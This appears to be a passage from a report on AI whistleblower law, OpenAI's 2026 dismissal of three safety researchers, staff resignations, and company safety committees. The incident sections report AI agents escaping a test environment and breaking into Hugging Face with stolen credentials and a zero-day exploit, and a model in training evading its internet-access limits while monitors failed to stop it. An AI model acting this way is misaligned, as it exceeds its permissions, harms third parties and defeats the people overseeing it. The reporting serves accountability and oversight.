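Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. His office presents it partly as a response to restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, and says that 22 groups have endorsed it. The bill was still in the Senate's health and labour committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

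The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect someone who reasonably believes that a company is failing to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It has no threshold of 50 deaths. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the labour secretary and, after 180 days without a final decision, sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back and twice her lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

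If the bill had been law in 2024, OpenAI could not have used Kokotajlo's equity to stop him from talking to a regulator or a member of Congress, but the bill would not have helped him talk to Vox. Sayidali and colleagues still call the bill the strongest proposal, with good reason, since SB 53 does not mention former employees. But Kokotajlo's complaint was largely that he no longer trusted the people in charge, and he might have struggled to describe that as a specific danger, even to a sympathetic official.

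### What the companies have published

OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only large developer to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic made narrower commitments in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises to apply as its models become more capable. It promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of that policy, and that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

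Publishing such a policy lets outsiders compare it with what the company later does, and lets job applicants read it before signing anything. SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, but its whistleblower provisions don't require companies to publish their internal procedures. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can change a statute.

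Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who takes a concern to a nonprofit evaluator or an independent researcher, and the EU directive would protect them only if the disclosure met its conditions for going public. Safety staff may well want to talk to such people first, because they can often judge a technical result better than an attorney general's office can. The omission became important after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

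## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact inside the company, along with Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while they say they were doing their jobs.

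### The Hugging Face incident

An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for their task from Hugging Face. They also exploited a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Ogles, a Republican, and Ramirez, a Democrat, who lead a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wanted to know how the agents had got past OpenAI's safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner.

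If OpenAI had investigated alone, everyone else would have had to take its word about its own failure. METR published a detailed report in late August, but it did not settle every question. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had sent OpenAI a list of questions on 10 August and was unhappy with the reply. In a follow-up letter, he pointed out that METR still listed as an open question whether the incident was "part of a broader pattern". He also asked what had happened to the credentials and data that the agents took.

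From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, an outside safety group, also tested OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). METR reported vulnerabilities in the version it examined. OpenAI told METR that it had patched those affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified this. OpenAI had therefore agreed to let at least two outside organisations examine its safeguards closely, and someone on its staff had to answer their questions.

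### What OpenAI told each researcher

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak's post on X about his dismissal. According to Korbak, OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. The head of safety said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. In their letter of 8 October, Korbak and colleagues add that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was writing its internal policies while the work went on. They say he made every effort to follow those policies as they then stood, and that METR and OpenAI could not have built trust without close communication.

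Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had approved the access so that she could help with recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked after that work ended. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without labeling them. She clicked on a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. If this is accurate, it would be a harsh reason to dismiss anyone. Her account is also the easiest of the three to check, because email systems normally log who opened each message and IT departments keep records of requests.

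Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people. At OpenAI he was trying to get rival companies to commit jointly to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI dismissed him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations". He also wrote on X that the company had put its near-term corporate interests ahead of safety in dismissing all three researchers. The letter responds only to the charge about outside contacts. It says that Balesni discussed the work with board members and senior executives, understood that senior people supported it, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

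The researchers defend their three cases together, but the cases are separate, and OpenAI could be right about one and wrong about another. Korbak's and Balesni's cases concern what an employee may tell outsiders, while Wang's, as she describes it, involves no outsider.

The letter also denies a more serious suspicion, that the researchers leaked information to the press. On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI apparently treated the article as a leak and looked for the source. The researchers say they don't know who the source was and that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Their point about motive is reasonable, because a rival who learns that OpenAI has gained an advantage from less readable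 reasoning has a reason to copy it. But somebody who wanted public pressure on OpenAI might have leaked the same information, so the argument doesn't rule anyone out.

### OpenAI's account

The company's first statement, on 1 October, said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It went further on 9 October, the day after the letter appeared. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding, after what it called a thorough investigation, that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot* (Welborn, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the breach of trust went "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and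 that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The Wall Street Journal reported more detail on 22 October. According to the Free Press Journal's summary of that report, OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its internal model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. In September, OpenAI's security staff called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had set messages to delete automatically after a set time in their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel, but EconoTimes notes that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

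At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, which had just helped test OpenAI's monitoring system. That makes it less surprising for OpenAI's safety staff to talk to him, but permission to test the system did not extend to hearing about the design of a new model.

OpenAI had good reasons to be strict. The design of a leading model is valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and a few weeks earlier the authorities had arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging one of the company's meeting rooms. A company can't let each employee decide which design details are harmless to share, especially over disappearing messages, because nobody can check afterwards what the employee shared. Outside scrutiny also depends on companies trusting the staff who deal with assessors to keep secrets. If safety researchers did leak a model's design, they made it harder for the next assessor to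 get access.

### What neither side has published

OpenAI has not said publicly which information the researchers mishandled, which policy they broke, or what the further breach was. It may have good reasons, since describing a leaked design would spread the leak and accusing named people of specific acts could lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI also sent its staff an internal memo, so employees may know more than the public.

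The researchers have left gaps too. Their letter doesn't mention Signal, Greenblatt or the search of their phones, although they wrote it after the September meetings. Constantin reports that they deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. This answers the accusation if they and OpenAI agree on what was confidential, which may be exactly what they disagree about. They have not published the approvals that Balesni says he had. (Any written approvals are probably on OpenAI's systems, which they can no longer open.)

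If no copy of the disappearing messages survives, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether the chats contained a secret. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as concealment, so the setting by itself is weak evidence of either.

It is also unclear whether the two sides are describing the same decision. Korbak says OpenAI's reason was the *way* he communicated with METR. That could mean he told METR too much, used the wrong channel, or worked more closely with the investigators than somebody senior liked. A written reason would have narrowed this down. The Navy nurse who refused to force-feed prisoners at Guantánamo at least saw the draft charges against him, and his lawyer had months to answer them.

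### When the employer decides afterwards

Suppose an investigator from METR had asked Korbak why OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the agents sooner. To answer fully, he might have had to explain how the monitor reads a model's reasoning, and perhaps why a newer model's reasoning is harder to read. The second explanation could be a trade secret. Sharing it might have broken a rule that OpenAI had not finished writing, but leaving it out might have led METR to the wrong conclusion about a serious security failure.

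A technical contact faces small versions of this choice many times in an investigation. He can ask a manager about the difficult ones but not about every message. The answer is often general encouragement, such as "we support this work", which doesn't tell him whether he may send a particular paragraph. If the company later decides that the relationship was too close, it can search hundreds of his messages and find some that look careless. This can happen without bad faith, because managers who have just read about their own model in the press will probably judge an old message more severely than they would have on the day he sent it.

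The employee therefore bears the risk of the unclear rule, and his safest response is to tell outsiders less. His successor, having seen what happened, will probably be even more careful. The assessor may notice only that the answers have become shorter. If METR asks for a test log and the new contact says he has to check with the lawyers, METR can't tell whether the log contains a real secret or the contact is afraid. Korbak and colleagues say that their former colleagues are already afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, but it would be odd if the dismissals had no such effect.

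OpenAI would reply that the policies were "clear", which doesn't necessarily contradict the letter. A rule about which messaging apps staff may use can be clear while a rule about what they may tell METR is still a draft. Unfinished rules are a poor excuse for violating the first kind of rule, but it is hard to see how the second kind could have been clear during an unprecedented investigation. The public statements don't specify which kind the violations involved.

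David Kern, who found the lung disease among the textile workers, had a different problem because he had signed a written agreement before entering the factory. He and the company could at least argue about its wording. An AI company could give its technical contact a similar agreement before an investigation begins. It would list the topics he may discuss, specify a channel that keeps a copy of every message, and name someone who will rule on doubtful questions the same day. The record would protect the company against leaks and let the employee prove what he had said. The letter urges OpenAI to do part of this by setting out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess.

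### Whistleblower law and private assessors

Korbak says in his defence that he was answering questions from investigators his employer had invited, which is ordinary work. Whistleblower laws offer little protection for work of that kind.

METR was investigating at OpenAI's request, but it is a private assessor, and neither California's SB 53 nor the federal bill covers reports to private assessors. If a researcher told METR about a dangerous flaw, the law would probably not protect that disclosure, though it might well protect the same report made to a manager.

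The researchers would therefore have a better chance with a claim based on what they said inside the company. Balesni had discussed the loss of readable reasoning with board members and executives. He would have to fit that problem to SB 53's narrow definition of a catastrophic risk and link his warnings to his dismissal. OpenAI would presumably respond with whatever its security staff had found. The case could at least force the company to produce the policy and the evidence, unless an arbitration clause kept the dispute out of court.

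Legislators could close part of the gap by extending legal protection to reports made to assessors the company itself has engaged. The company already trusts these assessors with some of its secrets and can require confidentiality by contract. But this change would cover Korbak's conversations with METR much better than anyone's private chats with Greenblatt.

### Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Gebru in 2020

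In April 2024 OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety for a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document about future safety measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had asked what was confidential in it and the company had pointed to a line about planning for AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028.

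He had also sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He says the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), OpenAI also complained about Aschenbrenner's conversations with a think tank and a message to a friend about his view that AGI would probably become a government project. Aschenbrenner says such conversations were normal at the company. Mowshowitz thought the list looked like the result of a failed search for misconduct, and that it would be much worse if OpenAI really did forbid such talk. This judgement assumes Aschenbrenner's account is complete, as Mowshowitz acknowledges with an "if true".

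The 2026 dispute closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. In both, a researcher shared material with outsiders after deciding that it was safe to share, and said that colleagues did the same. But Aschenbrenner's document was a single text that a third party could read and judge, whereas the Signal chats may never be readable again.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on AI ethics. In late 2020, managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says it fired her.

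Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and had reached internal reviewers a day before its deadline, when they needed two weeks. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for how well they covered the literature. If others had the same experience, Google held Gebru to a written rule that it rarely applied to anyone else. In February 2021 it also dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

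Le Roux's reply suggests that the most useful evidence in the OpenAI case would be how the company treated other employees who did the same thing. The official reason would look weak if many others had used Signal to talk to outside researchers and kept their jobs, while dismissals from product teams for the same conduct would weaken the researchers' suspicion about OpenAI's motives. The South African doctors who complained about Steve Biko's physicians also compared cases, attaching sixteen earlier ones to their complaint. Outsiders can't yet make the comparison at OpenAI because they don't know what its other employees did.

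### The letter from Congress

On 29 October Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman again, this time about the dismissals as well as the Hugging Face incident. According to Constantin, they called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had dismissed "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". That goes further than the evidence and the researchers' own account, since they deny sharing anything confidential. They did include OpenAI's position that it dismissed the three for breaking its rules.

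The members asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers to eleven sets of questions, but as twenty members of the minority party, they could not compel OpenAI to respond.

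The letter also discusses a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention this when it answered Casar's first letter on 31 August. If the report is right, safety staff identified the weakness in time, and the people who controlled the schedule chose to accept it. Nothing suggests that the company punished the two employees, even though it overruled their concern. At about the time of the House letter, OpenAI said that it had rerun the incident with its new monitors and that they had flagged the break-in more than thirty hours ahead.

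Besides a promise to protect whistleblowers, the members wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Altman had promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end METR's work, but that has not happened. In mid-November the company announced agreements with four assessors, including METR and Balesni's former employer, Apollo Research.

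## Whether to leave or stay

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, so they did not choose whether to leave. In the weeks around their dismissal, other researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and said publicly that the companies were endangering everyone. Some of their colleagues agreed about the danger but stayed. The two groups disagree about whether someone who believes this can do more good inside the company than outside it, and whether doing some good is enough to justify taking part in its work.

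### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon announced on 7 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and was not safety staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to behave worse.

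Two people who still worked at Anthropic then backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human). According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, he considers current models low-risk. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more they worry. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and stressed that he was speaking for himself.

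Executives at both companies are calmer, saying that safety and capability do not inherently conflict because more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better. Nolan points out that the consequences can be worse when such a model goes wrong.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to work at METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Benton wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the break-in partly through luck. Benton's main complaint was that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton therefore wanted stricter rules on reporting incidents and near-misses, and independent checks on whether companies meet minimum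 standards.

David Robinson had one of the jobs most exposed to dual loyalty, because he oversaw what OpenAI told the public about its own tests. He led transparency work on the safety team and oversaw the safety reports for twelve model launches, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October.

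Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that these were growing as the models became more capable. One of his examples came after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI had already tightened its security. A model in training got round the limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down, although it was designed to.

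An OpenAI safety employee who resigned wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

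OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company does not let its models outgrow its ability to control and protect them, and sometimes pauses training or delays a model for this reason. He also promised better real-time monitoring and more work with outside evaluators. His reply addresses the charge of haste better than the charge that nobody at OpenAI has run anything dangerous before.

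Many online commenters were more interested in Robinson's money. Some said that anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they held and how much they had sold. Others suspected a publicity stunt ahead of OpenAI's stock market listing. Robinson acknowledged in the essay that he had hired a PR firm, but wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. One defender replied that needing money before you dare to speak doesn't make what you say false. That seems right. Share ownership may help explain when people leave, but it is poor evidence about whether they are right. The suspicion also applies at least as much to those who stay, since many of them hold shares too.

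### Bengio's case for leaving

Yoshua Bengio, whose deep learning research helped make today's AI possible, published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer on 8 October (*Bengio*, 2026). He addresses "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" and tells those who truly put safety first to leave the leading companies.

For a long time he continued his research and played down colleagues' warnings that they were building something unsafe, telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that somebody else would fix it in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He stopped reasoning this way only after ChatGPT appeared and he saw how far the technology had come. He wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier.

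Yoshua Bengio says safety work at AI companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. Chief executives have often warned about the danger, but shareholders, the profit motive and the race itself constrain them. He does not expect governments to regulate in time. Safety researchers can also work elsewhere, such as at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, to which Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million.

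Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public. His own history is still a useful warning to them, because believing she can do the most good inside the company also lets a safety researcher keep her salary, colleagues and interesting problems. That belief could still be true, even though it is convenient. Motivated reasoning can also affect people who leave, since nobody wants to think they gave up a good job for nothing, and Bengio has an interest in staff leaving because he is recruiting for his own organisation.

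The claim that safety work doesn't slow the race is more important, and it is truer of some jobs than others. Suppose one researcher stops a coding agent from deleting customers' files. This makes the product safer, but it also helps it sell, so her work probably speeds the company up. Another researcher tests whether the agent is ready for release, and a bad result can delay it. Bengio's argument applies much more strongly to the first researcher than to the second, and most strongly to someone like Coxon, whose job was to improve model training.

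Bengio also writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this would probably rule out his own project, since nobody can promise that an AI system designed to be safe carries no risk. He doesn't need so strong a claim, because if Hubinger's estimate is even roughly right, the risk is far higher than any regulator would accept from a nuclear reactor.

### Access, replacement and speaking from inside

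People who stay usually give access as their first reason. Outsiders can't watch a model being trained, and even METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI invited it.

Benton writes that many safety researchers fear "less conscientious people" may replace them if they quit, but that they may contribute to enormous harm if they stay. The worry about replacement is reasonable, but it is easy to overestimate how much one person achieves by staying. If a researcher catches five serious flaws a year and her replacement would catch four, her staying means that one more flaw is caught each year, not five. The difference is larger if the company would leave her post empty for six months. It also grows if the most worried people keep leaving, because each new team will then be less worried than the last.

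When American psychiatrists refused to take part in interrogations in 2006, the job mostly moved to psychologists. Psychologists also refused in 2015, which left fewer people to take it over. Bengio's advice would therefore work much better if hundreds of people followed it together, but a researcher reading his letter alone can't know whether that many will.

There may be enough employees to act together. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training partly in response. This is probably the best evidence that staff can influence their companies without leaving. The evidence is limited, because signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and OpenAI said it had begun training a model significantly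 more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

Staff can also warn the public while they are still employed, as Hubinger and Marks did. So did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026) that the need for defensive AI must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Such warnings from senior staff can carry more weight than a resignation because they are less common. Many people had quit AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon did. In February, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By October, some readers of Robinson's essay were complaining that they saw a letter like it every two weeks.

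But these employees spoke in general terms. Hubinger gave a probability and said that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. He did not say that the company was about to release a particular model that had failed a particular test. A company that presents itself as more careful than its competitors can tolerate general warnings fairly easily, and they may even help its reputation. Its tolerance is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to someone who disclosed a specific result. OpenAI's three dismissals, whatever the true reason for them, will have made such a disclosure look riskier.

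The argument about less responsible competitors is also weak because staff at every company can use it. Anthropic's employees can say that if they stop, OpenAI will win, and OpenAI's employees can say the same about Google or a Chinese company. Each group may be right about some competitor, but the race continues. Coxon told Time magazine, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was work as safely as possible within it.

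### Physicians and soldiers

Doctors have an older version of this dispute. In a textbook the US Army published in 2003, Victor Sidel and Barry Levy, two American public health specialists, argued that one person cannot ethically be both a physician and a soldier. A physician's first concern is the patient, whereas a soldier's is the mission and obedience to orders. They see this conflict as part of the role, so neither a doctor's good character nor better army rules can prevent it.

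Military doctors reply that real conflicts are rare. On most days they treat fevers and broken ankles, and the army wants the patient to recover as much as he does. They also say that soldiers need care and someone has to be there to give it.

The reply that such conflicts are rare is weak in both fields. A district surgeon in Port Elizabeth might have gone years without a patient like Steve Biko, but his treatment of Biko still mattered more than his work on all the quiet days. It is also doubtful that the conflict is rare for AI safety staff. Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes", and he did not describe any improper order. If the main pressure is a launch schedule, it is constant, and a survey that asked staff how often managers had told them to hide a result would miss it.

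The argument from need is much stronger. A wounded soldier needs a doctor whether or not the war is just, and a doctor who opposes the war can treat him without approving of it. Some AI safety work is similar, such as the safety research related to mental health that Andrea Vallone led at OpenAI until late 2025. Someone who turns to a chatbot in despair needs it to respond well, whatever anyone thinks of the race to superintelligence, and a researcher who opposes the race could do that work with a fairly clear conscience.

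The argument is harder to apply to a model that the company has not yet trained. The soldier is already wounded, but people will need protection from the model only if the company trains it. The safety researcher may even help to bring it into existence, because a board, a customer or a regulator will accept a powerful model more readily if respected people have worked on making it safe. Army medicine has the same problem, since its official purpose includes conserving the army's fighting strength. Sidel and Levy's objection is nearly identical to Bengio's on this point.

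A defender of staying would answer that the company will train the model anyway. If so, the public's need for careful people inside is almost as real as the soldier's need for a surgeon. The company may well go ahead if one researcher leaves, but that is less likely if half a department does. People who agree about the danger can therefore reach opposite conclusions about leaving, depending on whether they imagine resigning alone or with others.

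Sidel and Levy object to one person being both doctor and soldier, so their objection doesn't apply to civilian doctors who treat soldiers. Benton has done something similar by continuing to examine AI companies' safety without working for one of them. Working from outside limits access more in AI than in medicine. A civilian surgeon can operate on any wounded soldier who reaches the hospital, but METR can examine an unreleased model only if the company agrees.

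Army doctors and AI safety staff also differ in how freely they can leave. An army doctor who turns against a war usually can't resign until her term of service ends, and the Defense Health Board would let her refuse a particular procedure but not refuse to serve in the war. AI safety staff can resign with a few weeks' notice, but they have no recognised right to refuse a single task and keep their job. Because a safety researcher can leave, he needs a better reason for staying than an army doctor, who can fairly say that she had no choice about being there.

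### What evidence would decide it

The dispute is partly about values, because some people would refuse to take part in a project they thought might kill everyone, even if their presence made it slightly safer. But much of it is about facts, some of which are in company files.

Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Somebody had to run those tests and report the failure, so this is good evidence that staying can change decisions. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure that month. Members of Congress were asking questions, and the company had notified more than a hundred institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). At a quieter time, executives had reportedly overruled two employees who warned that OpenAI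 was not properly monitoring its newest models. These two cases don't show how often safety staff succeed. Without revealing any secrets, a company could publish how often its safety staff asked for a delay or a change in the past year and how often they got it.

Five days after Coxon's announcement, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators continuing access to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed him. Coxon may have helped bring this about, but METR had published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in less than two weeks before he resigned, and those findings alone might have been enough. The effect of the Navy nurse's refusal to force-feed detainees at Guantánamo is easier to judge because so little else changed at the time, and the force-feeding continued.

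Robinson's departure allows a better comparison, because anyone can set the twelve safety reports he oversaw beside the next few. Readers can check how many days passed between the last test and the launch, whether the reports include failed tests, and how fully they describe what outside assessors found. If the reports become less thorough, he was probably achieving something by staying. If they don't change, his successor may be just as careful, or the work may have depended less on him than on the company's procedures. Better reports would be harder to interpret, because his public criticism might have improved them, but so might new laws or the assessors now working inside OpenAI.

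When safety leaders have left OpenAI, their posts have often changed or disappeared rather than going to a less careful successor, which is the usual fear. The company disbanded the teams that Jan Leike and Miles Brundage had led when they left in 2024, and it disbanded another, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, according to Gizmodo. The job of running safety systems did pass to an experienced insider in 2024, when Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021, took over from Lilian Weng, according to WIRED. When he left in 2026, OpenAI combined research and safety under Mia Glaese.

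This could mean that leaving does more harm than people expect, since a team that no longer exists can't catch any flaws. Or people may leave because they can see that the company is losing interest in their work. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before he resigned. Brundage had different reasons. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes him as expecting to have more impact at a nonprofit, where he could publish freely, and OpenAI offered to support that work. To separate these explanations, someone would need to know when the company decided to close each team and whether the leader had already given notice.

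A researcher deciding this winter can't wait for such evidence, but she can collect some about her own job. She could list the decisions she expects to influence over the next year, such as a delayed launch or a failed test that appears in the published report, and give the list to a friend outside the company. If she hasn't changed any of them by the end of the year, the argument that she should stay for the access has failed in her case. Giving the list to a friend matters because, as Bengio found, it is easy to think of a new reason to stay when the old one no longer holds.

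## Safety committees and outside assessors inside AI companies

A safety researcher who stays at an AI company can take a worrying result to a safety committee, and at Anthropic and OpenAI she may now also find outside assessors working on site. OpenAI's most powerful committee can halt a release but works in private. The assessors can publish their findings after the company redacts them, but they can't halt anything. They stay only as long as the company wants them.

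### The companies' own committees

The companies describe these bodies mainly in their safety policies, which they revise often. This section describes the bodies' powers mostly as stated in the 2024 and 2025 versions.

| Body | Who appoints it | Can it stop a release? | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | No. It makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides | Recommended rating the o3-mini model a medium risk in January 2025 |
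| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company | Yes | Its chair has declined to say |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Anthropic | Shares the final decision with the chief executive | Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Not directly. It elects a majority of the company's directors | Put Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, on the board in May 2025 |
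| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Google's management | They review and approve the plan for a model that reaches a danger threshold | Google has published little about their decisions |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal powers of these bodies. Sam Altman left it in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments that the committee could halt a release. Kolter told the Associated Press soon afterwards that he could not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

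The power to block a launch may have an effect even if nobody sees it used, because managers may fix a problem rather than risk a refusal. It may also have no effect. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model failed safety tests, so somebody at the company can stop a launch.

Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness. Jared Kaplan, who became responsible scaling officer in 2024, is one of the company's seven co-founders. He probably has real influence, since a chief executive is more likely to listen to a co-founder than to a junior safety lead. But he also owns a very large block of shares, and few people would lose more if a long delay hurt the company. The trust's members don't have this conflict of interest, but they would have to act through the directors, who could replace the chief executive, and that would be slow if a launch were only days away.

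These bodies also oversee models more than staff. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to both OpenAI bodies because these "hold oversight responsibility for safety". They wrote that a rumour was circulating about a memo at board level, and that nobody had put the allegation to them. A French labour inspector can block a company doctor's dismissal, but the committee's published powers cover safety decisions, not staff dismissals.

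### METR at Anthropic

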